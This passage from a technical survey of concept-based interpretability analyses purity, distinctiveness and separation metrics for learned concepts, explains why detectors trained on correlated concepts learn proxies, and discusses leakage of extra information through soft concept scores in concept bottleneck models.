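| Shape 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Concepts C and D are impure but distinct:

| | C | D | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shape 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shape 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shape 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shape 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Detectors A and B each respond to a single shape, but their distinctiveness is 0. Detectors C and D each split their coverage between two shapes, so their purity is 0.5, but their distinctiveness is 0.8.

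The published purity score can still fall when two concepts duplicate each other. If there are only five concepts and two of them cover shape 1, one of the two must be matched to a shape it doesn't cover. Its purity is then 0, even though it responds to only one shape.

### Why a higher score is not always better

Wang and colleagues compared BotCL with three other ways of finding concepts. ACE groups image segments. The other two work on the features that a network computes at each position in an image: k-means sorts them into clusters, and PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. With 15 concepts, the results were:

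| | Completeness | Purity | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.614 | 0.221 | 0.151 |
| k-means | 0.816 | 0.978 | 0.272 |
| PCA | 0.432 | 0.162 | 0.286 |
| BotCL | 0.925 | 0.744 | 0.452 |

The five matched k-means concepts have an average purity of 0.978, so none of them can be below 0.89. Each covers its own shape and almost nothing else, and the five shapes are different, so no two of these concepts are duplicates. The purity formula therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the k-means concepts are pure but repetitive, while BotCL's are less pure but more varied.

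Their distinctiveness is low because pure concepts cannot score high. Two perfect one-shape detectors for different shapes differ on only those two of the five shapes, so each pair scores 2/5 and a perfect set of five scores 0.4. The highest possible score for any five detectors is 0.6. If *n* of them cover a given shape and the others don't, *n*(5 − *n*) of the ten pairs differ on that shape. This is largest, at 6, when *n* is 2 or 3. If that holds for all five shapes, the score is (5 × 6) / (5 × 10) = 0.6, and partial coverage can't raise it.

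The values below are calculations from the formula, pairing each concept only with the other four, and not measurements:

| Five matched detectors | Purity | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Each covers one shape, all different | 1 | 0.40 |
| The same, except that two cover the same shape | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Each covers two shapes, and each shape is in two sets | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Each covers three shapes, and each shape is in three sets | 0.33 | 0.60 |
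| Each covers all shapes but one, a different one each time | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Each covers all five shapes | 0.20 | 0 |

A set of detectors that each respond to three shapes scores higher than a perfect set, and a set of detectors that each respond to four scores the same as a perfect set. The score is useful for recognising a set in which all the detectors do the same thing. But a score above 0.4 is a sign of impurity, because no set of one-shape detectors can score that high.

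BotCL's 0.452 is above this limit, so some of its matched concepts must cover several shapes. Wang and colleagues report that one concept covers only shape 3, while others cover more than one shape. Pure detectors with BotCL's completeness would score 0.4 × 0.925 = 0.37, which suggests that part of BotCL's lead comes from impurity. PCA shows more clearly that distinctiveness can be misleading, because it has the lowest purity and completeness in the table but scores slightly higher than k-means on distinctiveness. With five concepts instead of 15, PCA had the highest distinctiveness of all four methods, at 0.298.

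By the same calculation, k-means should score about 0.4 × 0.816 = 0.33, but the published figure is 0.272. It is unclear from the printed formula whether each concept is also paired with itself. Including those pairs would lower the expected score to about 0.26, which is closer to the published figure. It would also lower the score of a perfect set to 0.32 and the maximum to 0.48, so BotCL would still be above the limit for pure detectors.

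The task favors impure concepts in BotCL. Five of the 15 labels involve an either-or condition, such as "shape 2 or shape 3, but not both". BotCL's final layer is linear, and no weighted sum of two one-shape detectors can compute such a condition. If either shape alone raises the sum enough to predict the label, both together raise it further. BotCL therefore needs some concepts that respond to combinations of shapes. BotCL's accuracy was 0.998, compared with 0.747 for k-means. Wang and colleagues say k-means had low accuracy because it doesn't adapt its concepts to the task.

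### Duplicates that coverage misses

The distinctiveness score uses only the five matched concepts, even when a method has learned 15. If a method finds three identical detectors for each target shape, the matching picks one per shape, and the set receives perfect completeness, perfect purity and a distinctiveness of 0.4, the same as a set without duplicates. The results at 15 concepts therefore don't show how repetitive the full lists are.

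Averaging over pairs also hides isolated duplicates. In the table above, making one detector a copy of another lowers the score only from 0.40 to 0.36. With 50 concepts there are 1,225 pairs, so one duplicate pair would hardly change the average. *Concept Retrieval* (2025), which looks for groups of images that each share one concept with a given image, scores each concept by its distance to the nearest other concept. An exact copy then scores 0 regardless of the number of concepts, but averaging these scores over all concepts would dilute the effect again.

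Unlike a comparison of the detectors' outputs, coverage depends on location, so it can separate two shapes that always appear in the same images, provided that the concepts' regions are separate. It can't separate "red" from "round" in an apple, because the colour and shape are in the same place. Coverage also can't reveal extra information in a concept's value. Wang and colleagues found that BotCL's values encode details such as the size of the concept's area.

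### Distance between concept subspaces

Another approach compares concepts inside the network, without asking what they look like in the image. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, define a concept as a subspace of a layer's activation space, which may have many dimensions. To compare two subspaces, they find the pair of directions, one from each, with the smallest angle between them. Then they find the next closest pair that is perpendicular to the first, and so on until the smaller subspace has no directions left. With *m* such angles θ, in radians, the distance is

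Δ = √((θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₘ²) / *m*)

A distance of 0 means that the subspaces coincide or that the larger contains the smaller, and a distance of π/2 (about 1.57) means that they are perpendicular. If each concept is a single direction, Δ is the angle between them, which carries the same information as the cosine similarity of two CAVs.

They applied this measure to concepts from an image classifier, using ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they added concepts until the concepts accounted for half of the squared length of the class's weight vector:

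| Method | Concepts per class | Dimensions per concept | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 0.83 |
| Sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 | 1.19 |
| The same, forced to be perpendicular | 4.8 | 44.2 | 1.57 |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 1.57 |

Sparse subspace clustering groups activation vectors so that each is a combination of a few others in its group. Its concepts were farther apart than those from k-means, and Vielhaben and colleagues found them easier to tell apart by eye.

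The two methods that made concepts perpendicular, and so as far apart as possible, did not give the best explanations. To test which concepts mattered, Vielhaben and colleagues removed the corresponding regions from each image, starting with the most relevant concept, and filled the gaps with plausible background. For both perpendicular methods, accuracy fell after the first removal and then levelled off, so only one concept had a noticeable effect on accuracy. In a picture of a golden retriever, both methods grouped the dog's head and fur into one concept, while unconstrained subspace clustering separated them. The researchers point out that nothing in a network's training makes related concepts perpendicular. Forcing concepts to be perpendicular can replace the network's own concepts with different ones.

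Subspace distance is good at finding two concepts that use the same directions in the network, but it doesn't measure how often they are active together. Suppose one direction encodes "red" perfectly and a perpendicular direction encodes "round" perfectly. Their distance is 1.57, but their scores on the thousand pictures of fruit still have a correlation of 0.6. A very small distance also doesn't prove that two concepts are the same, since a narrow concept such as "red" may lie inside a broad one such as "colour".

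### The words people choose

Because explanations are meant for people, another test of distinctiveness is whether people describe two concepts differently. Wang and colleagues showed online workers the images that most activated a concept, with its region highlighted, and asked them to choose matching phrases from a fixed vocabulary or answer "None of them". Twenty people judged each concept learned from handwritten digits, and 30 judged each concept learned from bird photographs. The researchers then measured the mutual information between the answers for each pair of concepts. Mutual information is high when the answers for one concept help predict the answers for the other, so a lower value means the concepts are more distinct.

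| | Digits | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts marked by hand | 0.071 | 0.512 |
| BotCL | 0.199 | 0.549 |
| Random highlights | 0.438 | 0.574 |

For digits, BotCL scores about two thirds of the way from random highlights to hand-marked concepts. This is fair evidence that people see its concepts as different, but it covers only 8 of the 20 concepts because the other 12 never became active. The result for birds is much weaker. The scores for hand-marked and random concepts differ by only 0.062, and each has a standard deviation of about 0.03 across pairs, so the measure barely separates good concepts from meaningless ones.

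The bird vocabulary may be part of the reason. Participants had to choose a body part, a colour, a texture, an action and a background for each concept, and "black" and "perching" were common answers. Two concepts for different body parts could therefore share most of their answers. More generally, this kind of study can show which concepts look the same to people, but only in as much detail as the vocabulary allows. If the only word available is "wing", detectors for the wing's tip and base will look like duplicates. People may also give different names to detectors that respond to exactly the same images.

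Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, replaced the human judges with a language model. Their method, ECO-Concept, adapts BotCL's approach to text. It learns 20 concepts per task, and its distinctiveness score is the proportion that the language model judges to be unique. On a set of Twitter posts, 80% of the concepts from an older method, Concept-Shap, were meaningful, against 60% for ECO-Concept, so checking each concept on its own would have favoured Concept-Shap. But only 30% of Concept-Shap's concepts (6 out of 20) were unique, compared with 60% of ECO-Concept's.

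Sun and colleagues also retrained ECO-Concept without its distinctiveness loss. The proportion of unique concepts fell on all seven datasets, for example from 60% to 30% on restaurant reviews and from 60% to 55% on Twitter. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. On three datasets, removing the consistency loss reduced this proportion even more. Sun and colleagues explain that fewer concepts then had a clear meaning, so a low proportion can indicate meaningless concepts as well as repeated ones.

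Counting distinct phrases is a check that takes less compute. *S²COPE* (2026), which trains a vision-language model to propose visual concepts, tracks how many of the model's phrases are unique and how many remain after near-duplicates in meaning are removed. The model repeated itself heavily before training, and both counts rose as training went on. Removing near-duplicates catches pairs such as "red wings" and "wings that are red", but neither count shows whether the detectors for "red" and "round" respond to different pictures.

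### Purity and separation of text embeddings

In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) classify images using only text descriptions of them. A multimodal model writes several captions for an image, a program removes any class names, and a second model predicts the class from the remaining text. The method then finds phrases whose removal lowers the score of the correct class and groups them by meaning to form concepts.

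To evaluate these concepts, they use two measures introduced by Liu, Zhang and Gu (2025), in *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models*. Both rely on CLIP, a model that turns images and text into vectors in a shared space. For each class *k*, let **m**ₖ be the average vector of its concepts and **n**ₖ the vector of its name. Then

Purity = average of cos(**m**ₖ, **n**ₖ) over all classes

Separation = 1 − average of cos(**m**ₖ, **m**ₗ) over all pairs of classes

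These measures have little in common with BotCL's except the word "purity". They evaluate the concept vectors and never use a detector's output, so they would be the same if every detector were broken. Concepts that merely restate the class name get the highest purity. Separation compares classes rather than concepts, so repeating "red wings" ten times within one class does not lower it. Separation also falls when two similar species correctly share a concept. The measures can detect when a list of concepts has little to do with its class, or is nearly the same for every class.

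Concept vectors that mean nothing can look perfectly separated, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Liu and colleagues trained one set of concept vectors on bird photographs using only the classification loss. The vectors' separation was 100%, but their purity was 0.1%, and only 0.01% of them passed a language model's check that they described the intended classes.

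Cagliyan and colleagues report these results for birds, where "semantics" is the share of concepts that a language model accepts as belonging to their class:

| | Purity | Separation | Semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM, with concepts written by a language model | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| HybridCBM, the model of Liu and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Caption Bottleneck Models | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.92 |

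HybridCBM's high separation has been attributed partly to a training loss that pushes its concept vectors towards being perpendicular, but experiments by Liu and colleagues offer little support for this explanation. Adding the loss raised separation only from 76.9% to 77.1%. The loss also compares concepts within a class, and learned concepts with predefined ones, but does not compare one class with another.

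A difference in calculation may matter more. Liu and colleagues report a separation of 82% to 86% for ordinary text concepts written by a language model on the same bird dataset, while VLG-CBM's text concepts score 0.07 in the table above. The purity and separation listed for HybridCBM also match their published figures after rounding. If the two groups processed the vectors differently, the gap between 0.80 and 0.16 is weak evidence of which model has more distinct concepts.

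## Why concepts that occur together are hard to learn apart

Ordinary training can produce a "round" detector that ignores shape and responds only to colour. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Training rewards a detector for matching the concept labels, whatever part of the input it uses to do so.
2. A proxy matches the labels wherever the two concepts agree, meaning that both are present or both are absent.
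3. Only examples where the concepts differ can therefore favour the correct detector over the proxy.
4. The higher the correlation, the fewer such examples there are.
5. When two features fit the labels about equally well, networks tend to learn the easier one.

Only the last of these needs experiments to support it. The others follow from how training on labels works.

On the thousand pictures of fruit, a "round" detector that looks only at colour is right 80% of the time. If the counts change to 490 red and round, 490 neither, 10 red only and 10 round only, the correlation rises from 0.6 to 0.96 and the same detector is right 98% of the time. Learning about shape could then improve its accuracy by only two percentage points, although it is still wrong on every picture where the concepts differ. If each concept is present in half the pictures and their correlation is *r*, they differ in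 a fraction (1 − *r*)/2 of the pictures.

A detector trained only on concept labels can still fail to separate concepts that occur together. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) gives the example of wings that always appear against a blue background. A "wings" detector can use that background as evidence of wings.

### Why the easier feature tends to win

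In 2020, Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), the networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, so replacing the photograph didn't change them. Larger networks, regularisation and adversarial training didn't change this reliance on the digit. The 2026 paper adds that the photograph still appears among the networks' most important learned features, so a network can represent a feature that doesn't affect its predictions.

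A feature can also be easier to learn because it is more prominent. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied how well two features predicted a label and how easily the network could pick up each one. If the less predictive feature was easy enough to pick up, networks relied on it over the more predictive one. One image network did this when the less predictive feature was an object that covered more pixels.

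LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a result of this kind for a network with one hidden layer. Each input is a long list of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, which no weighted sum of them can compute. The third value equals the label on most examples. The network learns the third value first, and exponentially fast. It then classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, so they contribute little to further updates, and it barely learns the true rule. Accuracy approaches 100% where the third value agrees with the label and 0% where it doesn't, even when there is enough data that the network would learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent.

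The theorem requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. When the share stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut. A concept detector that did the same would be accurate but impure.

The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a learner as choosing the rule that gives the shortest total description of the labels:

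cost = bits to describe the rule + *N* × bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained

Here *N* is the number of training examples. Suppose a shape rule takes 500 bits more to describe than a colour rule (an invented figure). In the original fruit data, colour leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about each "round" label, while shape leaves none. Shape therefore gives the shorter total description after 500/0.72, or about 690, pictures. With the counts 490, 490, 10 and 10, colour leaves only 0.14 bits per label, so shape needs about 3,500 pictures to give the shorter description. With 1,000 pictures, a learner that minimises total description length would use shape in the first case and colour in the second.

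Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits whose colour partly predicted the label. Networks trained on little data relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape. Across all their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, though the networks switched gradually. More data didn't always help. When the images also carried watermarks that were highly predictive but hard to memorise, networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks with more.

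### Detecting a bill that isn't there

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, looked for proxies in the concept-predicting half of a CBM. They trained it on the same bird photographs and 112 attributes as Koh and colleagues. When they edited a photograph to remove the bird's bill, the model still predicted with high confidence a black bill, a bill shorter than the head and an "all-purpose" bill shape. It still predicted two of these concepts with high confidence after they removed the whole head.

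One edited photograph is only an illustration, so they also compared accuracy on test images where two concepts agree (both present or both absent) and on images where only one is present. A detector that has learned its own concept should do about equally well on both sets. They used balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on images with the concept and accuracy on images without it. Across 5,095 pairs of bird attributes, accuracy on the images where the concepts differ fell as the correlation rose. For concepts that tend to exclude each other, such as "small" and "medium" size, the pattern reversed, because the informative images are then those where the concepts agree.

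Only 18 of 903 pairs of concepts in German traffic signs had enough images of every kind for the same comparison. One pair was "number 1" and "number 2", with a correlation of 0.64. The "2" detector was less accurate where the concepts differed, which suggests that it was faulty. But erasing the 1 from signs hardly affected either detector, while erasing the 2 changed both, which suggests that the "1" detector was using the 2. Heidemann and colleagues think that other correlated features may explain the conflict. Testing two concepts at a time can miss a proxy made of several concepts.

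### Shapes that always appear together

To control the correlation, Heidemann and colleagues generated 10,000 images, each with two to four solid shapes. Each concept was the presence of one shape: a cube, sphere, cylinder, cone, torus (a ring) or icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). The researchers varied how often the torus and icosphere appeared together, kept the other shapes uncorrelated, and tested the detectors on images with no built-in correlation.

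The torus detector stayed accurate at every correlation. The icosphere detector failed at correlations of about 0.9 and above, and at lower correlations with less training data. If half the images contain each shape, at a correlation of 0.9 about 500 of 10,000 images contain only one of the two. With a fifth of the data, there are only about 100 such images. The icosphere also seemed harder to learn when there was no correlation, which fits the premise that detectors rely on the easier feature when two features occur together.

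A model trained on half the data at a correlation of 0.89 looked accurate on test images with the same correlation, so an ordinary test set did not expose the failure. Three other checks did: removing the icosphere from images to see whether the prediction changed, comparing images where the concepts agreed with images where they differed, and checking whether the peak of a saliency map fell on the icosphere.

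They then trained models at a correlation of 1 for all 15 pairs of shapes. These are some of the accuracies on uncorrelated test images:

| Pair | First shape | Second shape | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% | 142.6% |
| Torus and cube | 100.0% | 44.0% | 144.0% |
| Cone and cylinder | 98.5% | 44.5% | 143.0% |
| Cone and icosphere | 87.1% | 57.8% | 144.9% |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% | 144.5% |
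| Cone and torus | 67.2% | 77.5% | 144.7% |

The sums, which are not in the original table, are nearly constant, as they would be if both detectors in a pair learned the same function. Both would then be right where the concepts agree, and exactly one would be right where they differ. If a test image has two, three or four different shapes with equal probability, any two shapes are both present or both absent in 44.4% of images, so the accuracies should add up to 2 × 44.4% + 55.6% = 144.4%. In all 15 pairs, the sum is between 142.6% and 146.2%.

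This is strong evidence that each model learned a single detector for both shapes in a pair. Sometimes it detected one of the shapes well, usually the torus or the cone, which Heidemann and colleagues suggest have more distinctive features. In other pairs, it was a compromise that detected neither shape well.

Accuracy also fell for shapes outside the pair. When the cube always appeared with the torus, accuracy for the cylinder fell to 77.2%, even though its labels were uncorrelated with the others. The researchers suspected that cubes and cylinders share visual features, and that the network failed to learn these features because it could use the torus to predict cubes. Training a separate network for each concept raised the cylinder's accuracy by 21.1 points but barely raised the cube's, which supported this explanation.

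### Whether a detector looks in the right place

A detector that uses a proxy often depends on the wrong part of the input. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman and colleagues define a concept's local region in an input as a minimal set of features, such as pixels, that is enough to determine whether the concept is present. A detector respects locality if nothing outside that region affects its output. They measure this in three ways:

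- **Locality leakage** is the largest change in a concept's score that one can cause by altering the input outside the local region in any way at all. (This is not leakage in the sense of extra information in a detector's output.)
- **Locality intervention** is the largest difference between the concept's score for an input and its score for any other example in the dataset with the same label for that concept.
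- **Locality masking** compares the average change in score after blacking out the concept's own region with the change after blacking out the region of an unrelated concept. The first should be large and the second close to zero.

The first experiments used simple images with a square or triangle at each of several positions, where the shape at one position revealed nothing about the others. All the models reached perfect accuracy, yet locality leakage was always at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and above 0.9 for networks with seven layers. Deeper convolutional networks had more leakage even with the same number of parameters. Early stopping, weight decay and adversarial training could not bring leakage below about 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

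Correlated concepts are therefore not the only cause of poor locality. But a search over all possible alterations also finds strange images that no camera would produce. Masking gives a more moderate test, and the results for seven-layer models are quite different:

| Change in a concept's score | Own region masked | Unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|
| Squares and triangles | 0.500 | 0.052 |
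| Everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |

On the squares and triangles, the model had the worst possible leakage score of 1, but it clearly relied on the right region when the alteration was a plain black patch. On birds, hiding a body part affected the score for that part hardly more than hiding an unrelated part did. For example, the model could still predict the tail's colour with the tail covered. Newer designs that represent each concept with a vector or a probability distribution had smaller changes on birds, but the changes were almost the same whichever part was hidden.

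Training on more combinations of concepts helped. On an image set with eight shapes, the intervention score fell to 0.06 once the training data included half the combinations in the full set, and on birds and everyday scenes it fell to 0.14. The experiment removed every image with an excluded combination, so training sets with more combinations also had more images, which may explain some of the benefit.

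Raman and colleagues also proved that correlated labels make it possible to detect a concept accurately without looking at it. Suppose a model already detects some concepts perfectly, and we want to predict another concept, *j*, from them. Call a value of a known concept a clue if it determines the value of *j* with a probability of at least 1 − α, and suppose that each clue occurs in at least a fraction β of examples. With *s* clues, the theorem gives a detector for *j* that uses only the known concepts and has

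error ≤ α + (1 − β)*ˢ*

The first term covers misleading clues, and the second covers examples with no clue. In the fruit data with counts of 490, 490, 10 and 10, "red" and "not red" are both clues to "round", with α = 0.02 and β = 0.5. The bound is 0.02 + 0.5² = 0.27, but the actual error is 0.02 because every fruit has one of the clues.

The second term is reliable only if the clues occur independently. Suppose that every red fruit is round, half of the other fruit is round, and the dataset labels redness under three different names. The formula gives a bound of 0.5³ = 12.5%, but no detector that uses only colour can have an error below 25%. The theorem also shows only that such a detector exists, and whether training finds it depends on which feature is easier to learn.

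### Cards dealt at random and cards tied to a class

In their playing-card experiments, Furby and colleagues compared random deals and poker hands with a third dataset, in which every hand of a given class had the same cards. Every "pair", for example, consisted of the five of clubs, the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts. There were six classes and 11 different cards, so the model saw only six combinations of cards.

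They used a saliency method to trace each concept prediction back to the pixels. For models trained on random deals or varied poker hands, 70% to 80% of the evidence in favour of most cards came from the correct card. For models trained on the third dataset, that share was low for most cards, and the oracle impurity score was the worst, at 0.26. Yet these models had the highest concept accuracy, at 99.99%, compared with 99.93% for random deals and 99.91% for poker hands.

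The exceptions were the four of clubs and the four of spades, which the models located correctly. Each appeared in two classes, with different cards alongside it. Furby and colleagues contrast them with the two, three and four of hearts, which they say always appear together. But their list of hands also puts the three in another class, so only the two and the four always appear together. Appearing in two classes gives a model a way to isolate a card, but it doesn't ensure that the model will.

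They repeated the comparison on chest x-rays. When they kept only images with a few fixed combinations of findings, the saliency maps for all the findings in an image highlighted similar areas. With the original labels, the maps differed and often overlapped with the regions that radiologists had marked. The measured overlap showed a less clear difference. On average, no finding had more than about 40% of its evidence inside the marked region, and for some findings the fixed combinations scored higher. A model that uses one region for every finding will score well on a finding located in that region.

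### Changing the data

The simplest remedy is to make the informative examples count for more. Heidemann and colleagues multiplied the loss on images where only one of two correlated shapes was present:

| Concept and its partner | Correlation | Weight | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icosphere, with torus | 0.88 | 12 | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| Cube, with cone | 0.89 | 12 | 91.9% | 95.2% |
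| Icosphere, with torus | 0.94 | 14 | 71.9% | 80.6% |
| Cube, with cone | 0.94 | 18 | 75.6% | 83.2% |

If half the images contain each shape, the two concepts differ in 6% of images at a correlation of 0.88, and giving those images a weight of 12 raises their share of the total weight to 43%. At a correlation of 0.94, the concepts differ in only 3% of images. Weighting makes the network fit those few hundred images better, but it doesn't add the variety that a larger set would have. The experiments also had only one correlated pair at a time, whereas the bird data have many. An image that separates one pair may reinforce the correlation between another.

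Labelling each image separately can add variety that class labels lack. CBMs for birds are usually trained with the same concept labels for every photograph of a species, much like Furby and colleagues' fixed hands. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) tested a model that was forced by design to base each concept on local evidence. When trained on species-level labels, the model still predicted concepts about the body, wings and tail mostly from the head, but it used the parts of the body more evenly when trained on labels for each image. Restricting a detector to a small region therefore doesn't ensure that it uses the right region if nothing in the training data indicates which one that is.

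Localised labels provide that information directly. In the card data, an outline around each card would distinguish the two of hearts from the four even if they were always dealt together. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) trains a model to predict each concept from the regions most relevant to it, to get some of the same benefit. Neither approach helps separate "red" from "round", because they share a location.

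Another approach is to make images in which one attribute has changed. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, used an image generator to produce 38,400 pictures of birds with one unusual attribute, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown. They asked whether detectors trained on real birds would find the new attribute and report that the old one was gone. The last column is the average of the two results, for which random guessing would give 50%:

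| | New attribute found | Old attribute reported gone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, species-level labels | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| CBM, labels for each image | 32.8% | 73.6% | 53.2% |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 100.0% | 50.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66.5% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% |

The first of these models was about 96% accurate on ordinary photographs. For the yellow-crowned Blue Jay, a CBM predicted exactly the concepts listed for the species. The proxy for a concept can therefore be the whole bird rather than another single concept.

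Bader and colleagues report that every model detects the new attribute less than half the time, which they call worse than chance. This description is too harsh for the concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector. It rarely detects an attribute that is no longer there, and its average is well above guessing. The separate networks do no better than guessing, because they almost always output "absent". Labels for each image help only a little, perhaps because they are noisy. For the attributes tested, they agreed with the species-level labels only 57.5% of the time.

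Comparing separately trained models would not have revealed these failures, because detectors trained on the same correlated labels can all learn the same proxy. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained five CBMs on the bird data and connected the concept detectors of one to the final layer of another. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They take this as evidence that the concepts are reliable, but swapping detectors that had learned the same proxy would not lower accuracy.

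Bader and colleagues' images show new birds rather than the same bird before and after a change. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built matched pairs of images by editing a bird's attribute or removing an object from a scene and leaving the rest unchanged. They first matched features to concepts using labels on ordinary photographs, then checked whether those features responded to the edits. For one type of sparse autoencoder trained on birds, features from larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded to the edits much less reliably. A feature can match a concept's labels well merely because it responds to another concept that often occurs with it.

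These edited images have mostly served as tests so far. Training on them would address the cause of the problem, since each one is an example where two concepts differ. Heidemann and colleagues suggest generating such data as future work.

### Concepts that never occur apart

At a correlation of 1, no images show "red" without "round" or "round" without "red", so there are none to reweight, and no loss computed from outputs and labels can favour a correct "round" detector over one that copies "red". A larger sample with the same correlation doesn't help either. Which concept the detector learns depends on which is easier for the network to learn, as it did for the torus and the icosphere. A training method that favours complex features wouldn't solve this, because it would favour the wrong concept whenever the intended one is simpler.

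The missing information has to come from outside the labelled data. Outlines can provide it for concepts in different places, and new images for the rest. Image generators are an imperfect source of these images because they also learn from pictures in which concepts occur together. When Bader and colleagues prompted a generator for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, it tended to produce an ordinary Blue Jay. To get the yellow crown, they had to generate a second picture at the same time, showing a generic bird with a yellow crown, and keep the two pictures similar during the early steps. This worked because the generator had learned about yellow crowns from other birds.

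## Leakage: impurity without correlated concepts

A concept detector can be impure even when concepts vary independently in the training data and so can't serve as proxies for one another. This is because a soft score usually carries more information than a yes or no, and the rest of the model can learn to use the extra information. Researchers call this leakage.

### What a soft score carries

A detector trained to separate red fruit from other fruit gives each input a score that depends on how far the input lies from the learned boundary. A crimson apple might score 0.99 and a pinkish one 0.70. Both are labelled "red", but the scores also rank them by depth of colour. If redder apples are riper, later layers can predict ripeness from the "red" score, although nobody trained a detector for ripeness.

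Several detectors together carry much more information about the input than one does. If you know only your distance from one straight road, you don't know how far along it you are, but also knowing your distance from a second straight road that crosses it nearly fixes your position. Similarly, the scores of several detectors can act as coordinates for the input.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested for leakage on handwritten digits, with the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" and images that contained no 4s or 5s. Both labels were therefore "no" for every image, and half the digits were odd, so the true labels could predict odd or even with only 50% accuracy. The researchers used sequential training, so the final task couldn't shape the detectors. A second network still predicted odd or even with 69% accuracy from the detectors' two probabilities. The images vary most along one direction in pixel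 space, and position along that direction predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. The "4" and "5" scores correlated with this position at −0.72 and −0.67.

Their second example used points on a plane, each belonging to one of three concepts. The true concept labels predicted the final label with 74.5% accuracy, the detectors' unbounded scores with 95.9%, and the original coordinates with 99.3%. The detectors had barely transformed their input. Squeezing the scores between 0 and 1 lowered accuracy to 89.5%. This loses no information in principle, but it makes the information harder for the next network to use.

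High accuracy on the final task is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are related to the task. A soft "increased tremors" score might predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremors and the disease were unrelated in the data.

### A bottleneck with a concept missing

Joint training adds an incentive to leak, because training on the final task can change the detectors. Mahinpei and colleagues studied this with their three independent concepts, A, B and C, where the final label is "yes" if at least two are true. The labels for A and B determine the final label when they agree, which is half the time. When they differ, the final label depends on C and is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Without C, the best possible accuracy is therefore 75% and the best AUC is 0.875. A network trained on only the A and B labels reached both figures. A concept bottleneck model with units for only A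 and B reached an AUC of 0.999, so its units must have carried information about C.

The researchers compared it with their model of all three concepts, and with one that had units for A and B plus a free unit without a concept label. These are the AUCs of each unit's output for each concept:

| Model | Unit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three concepts | A | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| | B | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
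| | C | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| A and B only | A | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| | B | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| A, B and a free unit | A | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| | B | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| | Free | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The units for A and B carry the most about C when C has no unit of its own.

Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that the free unit doesn't reliably learn C. The average AUC of 0.4 is poor evidence for this, because it varied by 0.4 between runs. Nothing in training determines whether a high output of the free unit means that C is true or false, so an AUC near 0 would show that the unit had learned C just as an AUC near 1 would. The better evidence against this remedy is that the units for A and B still predict C with AUCs of almost 0.7.

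This makes it hard to tell how important each concept is. If A's unit also carries part of C, the unit's weight in the label predictor reflects both concepts. The three concepts matter equally in the true rule, but the trained label predictor made A look more important than it is. In a digit network trained with concept whitening, two concepts that mattered equally had final weights of 0.874 and 0.056.

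### When correcting a concept makes the answer worse

A concept bottleneck model is meant to let an expert improve its answer by correcting a mistaken concept. But if the label predictor has learned to use the extra information in a concept's score, replacing that score with the true value removes the information.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared bottlenecks whose units output probabilities with bottlenecks whose units output logits, the scores a network converts into probabilities. The two kinds could be equally accurate on concepts and final labels, but the logit models had higher impurity in almost every comparison. A logit can take any value, so it can carry more extra information.

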